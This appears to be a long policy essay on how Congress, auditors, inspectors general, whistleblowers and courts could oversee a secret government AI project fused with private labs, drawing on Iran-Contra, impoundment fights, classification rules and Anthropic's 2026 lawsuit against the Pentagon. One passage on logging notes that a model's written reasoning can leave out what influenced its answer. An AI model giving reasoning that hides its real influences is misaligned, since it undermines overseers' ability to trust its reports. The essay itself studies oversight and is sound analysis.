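National Security Council (NSC) staff secretly aided Nicaragua's rebels, the Contras, with money that Congress hadn't provided. The CIA had armed the rebels earlier. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), Newsweek exposed the CIA's role in November 1982, which led Representative Edward Boland to propose the first limits on aid. Congress capped aid at $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year and cut off all military funding in October 1984.

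President Reagan told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul". According to the *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the president, his national security adviser and the NSC staff then raised $34 million from other countries and $2.7 million from private donors. Oliver North, an NSC aide, directed a private organisation called the Enterprise, which had its own aircraft, ship, airfield and Swiss bank accounts.

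The arms sales to Iran brought in more. *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter of the independent counsel's report, traces $47.6 million into the Swiss accounts. Of that, $30.3 million came from selling US government missiles to Iran and replacements to Israel, but the Enterprise passed only $12.2 million of this to the government. It illegally kept about $16 million and spent some of it on the Contras. North testified that William Casey, the CIA director, wanted a permanent "off-the-shelf" organisation that could act around the world without Congress reviewing it.

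The ban covered the CIA, the Pentagon and any other body "involved in intelligence activities", and administration lawyers had argued that the NSC staff was not such a body. A ban on funding an AI project would therefore need to name the White House. The committees called the scheme an evasion of "the Constitution's most basic check on executive action". Most of their Republican members dissented, arguing that control of spending doesn't make Congress supreme in foreign policy.

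The Enterprise had to hide its income, and officials lied to Congress to protect it. The secret lasted about two years, until Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its planes in October 1986 and captured a crew member. An AI company that works with the government doesn't need to hide its income, because it earns its money legally and in public.

### When a president refuses to spend

A president could use impoundment, the refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated, to defund the overseers of an AI project, though not to fund the project itself. Suppose Congress appropriates $10 billion for the project's computing and $200 million for a board to inspect it. A president who could spend the $10 billion and withhold the $200 million would get the project without the inspections.

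Richard Nixon impounded money on a large scale in the early 1970s. Opponents brought more than 60 lawsuits, and courts consistently rejected his claim that the Constitution let him do it, according to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the Supreme Court case *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). Congress then passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, explains the process in *Impoundment Control Act*. A president who wants to cancel funding sends Congress a proposal and may hold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. Unless Congress passes a bill approving the cancellation, the agency must make the money available. If it doesn't, the head of GAO can sue.

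A "pocket rescission" is a presidential proposal to cancel funding, made so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are over. Trump made one on 28 August 2025 for $4.9 billion of foreign aid. A district judge ordered the government to commit the money anyway. On 26 September, four days before the money was due to expire, the Supreme Court suspended that order for the $4 billion still in dispute. The majority's unsigned order took the "preliminary view" that the 1974 act barred the aid groups' lawsuit, and it gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs. Kagan and two other justices dissented, arguing that under the act's first section, nothing in the act affects anyone's claims in a lawsuit over impoundment. She also noted that a month earlier the government had told a lower court the opposite of the majority's view.

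Trump repeated the manoeuvre on 25 September 2026, this time with $810 million for health, education and other domestic programmes. The fiscal year had five days left, and the House was away until after the midterm elections. Four days later, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the president could not withhold the money past its expiry. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) predicted that this would have little practical effect unless GAO went to court. The White House argues that the act doesn't expressly forbid pocket rescissions, and its budget director, Russell Vought, dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan". GAO's record doesn't fit that charge very well. In 2025 it found several violations, including some over medical research grants and the Head Start preschool programme, but it also cleared the administration in several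 cases, including the pause of a water-recycling programme.

An appeals court ruled two to one in August 2025 that only GAO could sue under the 1974 act, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025), so much now depends on whether GAO is willing to sue. A GAO spokesperson called a lawsuit a "last resort" in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*. GAO also depends on politicians. House appropriators proposed deep cuts to its budget in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appropriators Tee Up More Bills for House Votes* (2026), and the president nominates its head. When the previous head was about to retire in December 2025, critics quoted in Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* feared that a loyalist would end GAO's investigations. That had not happened by September 2026, when GAO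 ruled against the president again.

Congress has tried to protect its appropriations, with mixed results. NOTUS reported that a Republican appropriator, Mario Díaz-Balart, wrote a clause giving Congress 45 extra days to consider late requests to cancel funding, but removed it after Vought objected. According to AlterNet's *Republicans in Congress quietly voted for backdoor effort to tie Trump's hands*, the spending bills Trump signed early in 2026 included language against pocket rescissions. Trump still attempted another that September. Democrats were then working on tighter wording for the next bills, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026).

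Courts have done more to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator whose funding the administration tried to cut off in 2025. In September 2026 a judge found the attempt unlawful, and Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, notes that two others had ruled similarly. Courts might also protect an AI inspection board, but the project could train several generations of models during a year of litigation. It would be safer for Congress to bar the project from spending its computing money unless the board had received its own funding.

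### A partner with its own income

The Manhattan Project had no customers, so its managers had to go back to Congress when the money ran out. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies that it spent about $21 billion in three months. At that rate, OpenAI would spend as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost, in 2026 prices, in about five months. Its revenue alone would cover that cost in less than a year.

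Adjusting for inflation understates how large the Manhattan Project was for its time. It cost nearly 1% of a year's national output, which today would be around $280 billion. OpenAI would need more than three years to spend that much, but even by this measure one private company is working on the scale of the largest secret weapons programme in American history, and it doesn't need Congress to appropriate the money.

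The government is a small customer. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with OpenAI was worth up to $200 million, or 2% of one quarter's revenue, so cancelling it would barely affect the company's research. OpenAI's losses matter more than the contract because investors have to cover them and can stop. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that OpenAI's own documents had projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, while Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. A lab that loses money might one day need a government rescue, which would give Congress a say, but a profitable lab could support a president's project for as long as its management wanted to.

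Congress would still control what the government itself contributes to the project.

| What Congress could cut off | Could the company replace it? | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Classified computing | Only partly; it could build the data centre, but officials must approve it for secret material | Strong: the models lose access to intelligence and military networks |
| Government staff | Not for decisions that only officials may lawfully take | Strong, if the project still needs those officials |
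| Energy | Mostly; it can buy power from utilities or build its own plants | Weak: Congress can refuse federal land and loans |
| Purchases of AI services | Yes, by charging almost nothing | Weak on its own |

Part of what the last row describes has happened. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. They were presumably hoping for later sales rather than trying to weaken Congress, but an agency can afford a $1 system even if Congress cuts its budget. A rider that forbids officials to use a system for a given purpose would therefore work better than cutting the money to buy it.

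The laws against outside funding also have some gaps. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the Pentagon used its power to accept gifts to take $130 million from a private donor towards soldiers' pay. Democracy Forward reported several possible breaches during that shutdown to GAO in *Potential violations of the Antideficiency Act* (2025). No official appears ever to have been prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute.

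Congress has the most control over the project where the president needs paid officials to direct it and act on its results. If AI agents on a company's machines did that work, a rider on a spending bill would affect fewer people. The Constitution forbids Congress from changing the president's own pay during a term.

### Government shares in the labs

In June 2026, Trump and Bernie Sanders both favoured public stakes in AI labs but differed on how the government would get them. Sanders's bill would take the shares by law. According to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026), Trump wanted a "partnership", and his officials discussed having companies hand over shares voluntarily, with the returns perhaps going to households. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. David Sacks warned that nationalisation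 would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way.

A president doesn't necessarily need a new law to acquire shares. Lichtenberg reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the administration already held stakes in about 20 companies. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel by converting into shares some $8.9 billion that Congress had provided as grants to subsidise factories.

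Such stakes would probably not give a president much spending money. Dividends normally go to the Treasury, and officials can't spend them unless Congress appropriates the money. A company with OpenAI's losses also has no profits to distribute. Even if a lab paid out $5 billion a year, a 10% stake would yield $500 million, compared with a defence budget of around $1 trillion.

That could change if Congress set up a fund whose managers could spend its income without asking Congress for approval each year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that Congress may finance an agency this way, in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. If a president controlled such a fund for AI, later Congresses could cut off the money only by passing a law over a likely veto.

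The voting rights matter sooner. Sanders argued that public ownership would let the federal government block company decisions that could harm Americans. But executive branch officials would probably cast the government's votes, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss those officials. Congress would have most of its leverage before the government acquired the shares, when it could still write limits on their use into the law. If the president acquired the shares by agreement with the companies, as the administration was discussing, Congress might never get to set those limits.

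### When Congress did cut off the money

Congress has ended military and intelligence programmes by refusing to fund them. In June 1973 it voted to stop paying for the bombing of Cambodia. Nixon vetoed the bill, but Congress kept adding the ban to spending bills that he needed, and he accepted a cut-off date of 15 August, when the bombing stopped. Two and a half years later, a rider to the defence spending bill ended the CIA's covert support for factions in Angola's civil war. Since 2011 riders have also stopped successive presidents from moving prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States, which helped to defeat Barack Obama's plan to close the prison.

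The closest precedent for an AI project is Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Its director was John Poindexter, who as Reagan's national security adviser had approved using money from arms sales to Iran to fund the Contras. After a public outcry, Congress ended the programme's funding in September 2003. But in the same law, Congress knowingly kept paying for some of the tools, which intelligence agencies could use against foreigners under a programme described only in a classified annex.

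These cut-offs worked because the programmes had no other source of money and the people running them obeyed the law. In Iran-Contra, officials disobeyed the law, and a fused AI project might have other sources of money.

Congress will have more reason to use its power starting in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after winning the midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. If the stopgap funding that legislators expected in December lasts into February or March, the new majorities will help write the final spending bills for the year. They could refuse to fund a classified AI system or attach conditions to the money.

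Trump could veto those bills, and the government would then shut down until one side gave way. The 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days. Much military work continues during a shutdown because the Antideficiency Act exempts work that protects life and property. Congress also provides some money outside the annual bills. In July 2025 a Republican Congress gave the Pentagon about $150 billion that it can use until September 2029, and NOTUS's *Congressional Appropriators Worry Their Committees’ Powers Are Waning* reported in 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security might get money the same way. The new majorities can take such money back only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

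## Secrecy, inspectors general and whistleblowers

Congress can attach conditions to an AI project's funding only if members know what the project does, and hidden appropriations make that harder to find out. Members also need to know what the systems have done and on whose orders. Most of what they hear about secret programmes comes from officials who answer to the president. Inspectors general, congressional auditors and whistleblowers can correct those accounts, but the executive can obstruct each of them.

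### What Congress gets to see

Presidents control most government secrets by executive order. Officials acting under the president's authority classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much harm its release could cause. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that this authority comes mainly from the president's role as commander-in-chief. Barack Obama's 2009 order barred officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the executive branch enforces such rules itself, and any president can rewrite them.

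Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but agencies decide what to show them. Their aides do need clearances and often can't attend the most sensitive briefings. The absence of aides matters more for AI than for many other secrets, because few legislators could judge an account of a training run without expert help.

By law, the intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate Intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. A covert action, meaning an operation abroad in which the government intends to hide its role, also needs a written finding from the president. In extraordinary circumstances the president can show the finding only to the Gang of Eight, made up of the two party leaders in each house and the chair and senior minority member of each Intelligence committee. Since 2010 the president has had to give them written reasons for the restriction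 and send the rest of both committees a general description.

Presidents have also limited briefings to a few members of Congress for programmes that were not covert actions. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration did this with the NSA surveillance over which Justice Department officials nearly resigned in 2004. One of the members briefed, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003. He wrote that he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy, which he could publish only after The New York Times exposed the programme more than two years later.

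A member of Congress who learns of wrongdoing can take the drastic step of disclosing it in Congress, where the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But colleagues can punish a member who does this, and agencies would be reluctant to brief that member again.

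Special access programmes restrict information to a named list of people. The Pentagon reports on its own programmes each year to the Armed Services committees and the defence appropriators, and must normally notify them 30 days before starting a new one. For an especially sensitive programme, the defence secretary can waive the full report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. That is about eight people, most of whom are not among the eight members of Congress who can be briefed on the most sensitive covert actions. If an intelligence agency and a military command shared an AI project, each could brief its own small group, and possibly nobody in Congress would know about the whole project.

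These rules apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has also made information about how to design nuclear weapons or make their explosive material secret from its creation, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing a journalist's article about the hydrogen bomb, which was based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the rule can stop people from discussing their own work.

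Congress has passed no such law for AI. If it did, officials could forbid a lab to reveal its own discoveries, even to most legislators. The original atomic law included a strong check on secrecy by creating a joint committee of Congress with its own right to full and current information. Congress abolished that committee in 1977 but kept the secrecy rule.

### The double black box

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer under Joe Biden, argues that even if the right members of Congress are briefed on an AI system, they may be unable to oversee it. National security agencies are already a black box to outsiders because their work is secret. Advanced AI is a second one because even its operators often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. When an agency uses opaque AI, Congress, courts and the public have more trouble telling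 whether it is acting lawfully and competently. The officials in charge may not know either, so the problem can arise even if nobody lies.

The usual remedies for secrecy and for opacity also conflict. Congress oversees secret programmes by briefing a few cleared people, who are rarely experts in machine learning. Developers learn about opaque AI partly by letting many outside researchers test it, and most of those researchers have no clearance.

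In an invented example, an agency uses an AI system to screen two million travellers, 200 of whom are real threats. It tells a committee that the system catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags only one innocent traveller in a thousand. Both figures are true, but the system flags 180 real threats and about 2,000 innocent people, so about eleven out of every twelve people it flags are innocent. The committee could work this out only if it knew how many real threats there were or what happened to the people the system flagged, and the agency keeps those records inside a special access programme.

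If the committee obtained the records and asked why the system picked out a particular woman, the analysts could show it her data and score, but they couldn't say which facts produced the score. If the system had learned to treat donations to an opposition group as a warning sign, the agency might not know. If she sued, the government could try to withhold the evidence under the state secrets privilege.

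The strongest objection to Deeks's argument is that AI systems can leave fuller records than people do. An agency can log every instruction an AI agent receives, every file it opens and every action it takes. Investigators can also run the same system again with one fact changed. In the example, they could delete the woman's donations and see whether her score fell. They can't rerun an official's decision this way, and officials forget things, have unrecorded conversations and shred documents. During Iran-Contra, National Security Council staff deleted thousands of electronic messages, but investigators recovered many of them from backup tapes.

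Logging government AI use is a good answer to the opacity of AI, though an incomplete one, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. It does much less about secrecy, because someone inside the executive decides whether to keep the logs and who may read them. In 2005 CIA officials destroyed 92 videotapes of detainees, some of which showed brutal interrogations. Overseers could have learned more from those tapes than from most written reports, but only while the tapes existed. A logging requirement would therefore help mainly if an outside body could get the logs before anyone deleted them.

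### Inspectors general

Inspectors general probably have the best legal claim to such logs. They have a right to their own agency's records and can subpoena documents from outside it. In a fused project the subpoena power could matter more, since the evidence might be on the company's servers. An inspector general reports to the agency head twice a year, and the head must send the report to Congress within 30 days, with any comments. If the inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head must send that report within seven days.

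The defence secretary can forbid the Pentagon's inspector general to begin or finish an investigation, or to issue a subpoena, if the matter involves operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets and the secretary judges that national security requires it. The attorney general, the homeland security secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA have similar powers. The energy secretary has no such power, so an AI project would be more open to inspection in the Energy Department than in the Pentagon.

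An agency head who halts an inspector general's inquiry has to explain the decision to congressional committees, which reveals that there was something to investigate. That may be why agency heads rarely use this power. In January 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno used it to delay publishing a report on alleged cocaine dealing by supporters of the Contras. The report came out six months later.

Instead of halting an inquiry, a president may be able to replace the person running it. A president may dismiss the inspectors general of the major departments for almost any reason, but a 2022 law requires 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons specific to each case. On the night of 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notifying Congress beforehand. They learned from short emails that they had lost their jobs immediately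 because of "changing priorities". Those dismissed included the inspectors general of the Defense and Energy departments, either of which could plausibly run a national AI project.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. That makes the notice rule very weak. It mainly gives an inspector time to finish urgent work and Congress time to object, and a president who ignores it takes that time away with almost no consequences.

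Trump has since chosen replacements for many of the inspector general posts. By law he should disregard political affiliation, but for the Labor Department he chose Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, but later released some of it.

The offices have still produced unwelcome findings. In December 2025 the Pentagon's acting inspector general reported that Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned air strikes in Yemen from his personal phone over Signal, a messaging app. Hegseth refused to be interviewed and gave a written statement instead. The investigators had a legal right to every record, but they couldn't get a full copy of the messages from him. They had to rely partly on messages published by The Atlantic,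 whose journalist had been added to the group chat by accident.

Congress might try to protect inspectors general by letting a president dismiss them only for misconduct. It isn't clear that such a law would survive *Trump v. Slaughter*. Inspectors general only investigate and report, which would help in defending the law, but they work inside departments that the president runs.

### Auditors who work for Congress

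GAO doesn't have that problem, because it belongs to Congress, but it has trouble getting access to secrets. It can sue an agency that withholds records, unless they concern activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies have long argued that only the Intelligence committees should oversee them. A 2010 law required the director of national intelligence to write rules for cooperating with GAO, but the resulting directive still lets agencies withhold much about their core intelligence work.

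Congress has also made little use of the access GAO does have. In 2008 the head of GAO told senators that his staff had office space at the NSA but didn't use it, because Congress wasn't asking them to do any work there. GAO regularly audits ordinary Pentagon programmes, so it could examine a military AI project fairly closely as long as it was not an intelligence programme.

### How a cleared employee can tell Congress

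An employee who takes a secret to a newspaper risks prison. For people who work for the intelligence agencies, including contractors, a 1998 law and its later amendments provide a legal route to Congress:

1. The employee reports an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law or a false statement to Congress, to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the agency head.
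3. The agency head has seven days to forward it to the Intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects or distorts the complaint, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow instructions for protecting the secrets in it.

The best-known intelligence whistleblower complaint almost didn't reach Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence didn't forward it within the required seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised that the whistleblower law didn't cover a president's conduct. Atkinson then told the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents, and the administration released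 it after a public dispute. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

Congress has since made the inspector general the sole judge of what counts as an urgent concern. But the concern must still involve an intelligence activity, so a complaint about an AI system that White House aides used for something else might not qualify. Complaints can also still reach Congress late. An intelligence employee filed one in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, and congressional leaders didn't see it until February 2026. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless and denied blocking it.

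The law forbids reprisals against whistleblowers, but they mostly have to seek protection from the executive branch, and an agency can end someone's career by taking away a security clearance. At private labs, a California law passed in 2025 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. Lab staff without clearances can usually describe their own work to a senator without breaking any secrecy law, though they may breach a contract with their employer. If the labs joined a classified project, many more of their staff would need clearances, and fewer could speak freely to Congress.

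### The encryption discoveries of 2026

The labs and the executive were already sharing important secrets in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told "the US government" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

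*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private conversations between AI companies and the government that had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models, that their work on the relevant mathematics was going much faster than expected. The administration asked the companies to pause that work. VandeHei couldn't tell whether all three had done so, but sources cited in a Reuters report said they had, Anthropic since October and Google since November (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post).

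The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected some encryption in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer standards, and listed several methods to remove without saying whether anyone had broken them. Cryptocurrencies plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On 5 December the White House circulated the companies' statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

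Officials had a good reason for some of this secrecy. A detailed early warning could have helped attackers exploit the weak encryption before anyone replaced it. VandeHei also reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and he considers the government's handling smart and proactive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thought the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

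The security researcher Christopher Soghoian is more critical. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he writes that the people who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, which leaves the public and policymakers with "breadcrumbs". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, didn't name the affected algorithms. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover flaws in the mathematics itself.

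It is unclear what Congress was told. The companies' statement doesn't mention Congress, and VandeHei's account of months of private talks names two executive agencies but no committee. The Intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight may have had a classified briefing, but they may not have had a right to one. Agencies have to keep the committees informed of "intelligence activities", but a government lawyer could argue that neither a company's discovery nor a request to stop research counts as one.

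Legislators could have learned about the pause without learning how to break any encryption. The request raised the policy question of whether a spy agency should be able to get private companies to stop lawful research. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". The June order on early access gave the NSA's director no power to hold back a model. If VandeHei's report is right, officials have been using a power that Congress never granted, and secrecy makes it hard for most members to find out how often or why.

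In early December, the NSA was considering stricter rules that, according to The Jerusalem Post, would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Wheatley (2026) notes in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that foreign researchers might have to stop working on their own discoveries. The rules would come close to the atomic-energy rule, but without a law passed by Congress or a committee entitled to be informed. A cleared researcher who thought the NSA was misusing a classified finding could no longer simply call a senator, and might have to start with an inspector general whom the president can dismiss.

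## Courts and judicial deference

If Congress never hears about an abuse, someone harmed by it might still take the government to court. Suppose a refugee charity suspects that a fused project's AI systems are reading its messages to clients abroad. To get a ruling on whether this is lawful, the charity has to show that the government has harmed it, find evidence a court may use, and persuade judges to question the executive on national security. Even if it wins, the ruling will protect the charity only if officials obey it.

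### Suing over a secret harm

Federal courts only hear plaintiffs who have standing, which requires a concrete and particular injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a future injury must be "certainly impending". Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a 2008 law that let the NSA collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They regularly spoke to people the NSA was likely to target. The majority replied that five things would have to happen before the NSA recorded any of them, starting with a decision to target one of their contacts. Some plaintiffs had spent money to meet contacts in person rather than risk being recorded, but the majority held that spending money to avoid a speculative harm doesn't create standing.

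The majority added that the law would not escape review, because prosecutors had to notify any defendant against whom they used the results. The Justice Department had assured the justices of this, but prosecutors weren't doing it. They started only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in June 2013. One of the documents was an order for Verizon customers' phone records, so the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now prove that the NSA had its records. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the phone-records programme unlawful.

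AI makes standing harder to establish. If software does the reading and sorting, fewer people know about it and could leak proof. The harm may also be harder to notice. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them had no standing to sue for damages because the agency hadn't sent their files to any business. By the same reasoning, a false AI risk score in a government database might not count as an injury until an official acted on it, and the person affected might never learn that the score was the reason.

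### Evidence the government can withhold

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which three widows sued over the 1948 crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report. The Supreme Court ruled that only the government can claim the privilege, and that the head of the department must personally consider the matter before formally making the claim. The judge must accept the claim if there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, even if the plaintiff badly needs it. If that danger is already clear, the judge should not insist on reading the evidence in private.

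The families obtained the declassified report about fifty years later. It described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. In 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case.

A judge can also dismiss a whole case if the two sides can't argue it fairly without revealing state secrets. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA, alleging that the agency was copying its internet traffic. In 2021 an appeals court agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence to overcome the challenge to its standing to sue, but dismissed the lawsuit because the government couldn't have defended itself without revealing how the surveillance worked.

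The government often argues that harmless-looking facts can reveal a secret when an enemy puts them together. AI makes that argument more convincing, because a foreign agency with a good model could piece together far more than human analysts could.

### How far judges defer

Judicial deference means that a court accepts the executive's judgement on a question instead of forming its own. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a labourer at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal. It reasoned that officials with the necessary expertise should predict who might betray a secret, and that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

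The ruling was about security clearances, but government lawyers cite it much more widely. It would apply directly to a fused project, where an engineer who lost a clearance after objecting to an order would struggle to get any court to examine the official reason. The engineer might still have a constitutional claim. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, the Court allowed a man to argue that the CIA had violated his constitutional rights when it dismissed him after he said he was gay.

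Rozenshtein describes a long pattern of courts deferring to presidents in emergencies, from Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports to the internment of Japanese Americans and Trump's first-term travel ban. His exceptions include the steel seizure case and two others, *Hamdi* and *Boumediene*, that gave people imprisoned after the attacks of September 2001 a way to challenge their detention. In all three cases, the plaintiffs knew what the government had done to them.

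AI weakens the case for deference but may well increase it in practice. Judges defer partly because officials understand security better than they do. That is a poor reason if the officials can't explain why their AI system flagged someone, but a judge who understands the system even less may hesitate to overrule it. Rozenshtein also warns that a president's own AI might decide what counts as an emergency.

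### What a court can order

Courts normally direct their orders at officials and agencies and avoid ordering the president to do anything. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a judge's order can generally go no further than the plaintiffs need. For example, if a charity sued to stop the project from reading its messages and won, the project could continue reading everyone else's, unless the charity had sued on behalf of a whole class.

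Presidents usually obey final judgments, as Truman did over the steel mills, but officials sometimes test the limits of orders issued earlier in a case. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador. The planes didn't turn back, and officials later argued that his written order didn't cover flights already outside US airspace. Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt, but appeals judges repeatedly delayed his inquiry. Judges rely on marshals who work for the Justice Department to enforce their orders, and a president can pardon criminal contempt.

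Compliance is also harder to check with AI than with planes, because officials could delete the charity's messages but keep a model trained on them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic faced few of these obstacles when it sued the Pentagon in March 2026, because Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media that they were punishing the company. The facts below come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026).

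In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Even when Hegseth set his deadline on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable".

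Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, one covering the Pentagon's national security systems and the other, from 2018, covering information technology that federal agencies buy. The next day Emil Michael, who had written the memo calling Anthropic "hostile", emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

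Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under the 2018 law. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the penalties challenged in her court. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the separate designation under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

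On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and had conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. When Lin asked whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

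Anthropic lost one broad claim, that Trump had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products. Lin's remedy binds the agencies that carried out Trump's directive, and he was not a party to the case.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Why the courts disagreed

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
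|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the older law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Motive the court found | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Chance to respond | None beforehand, with no emergency to excuse that | Prompt notice, then a fair chance to contest |

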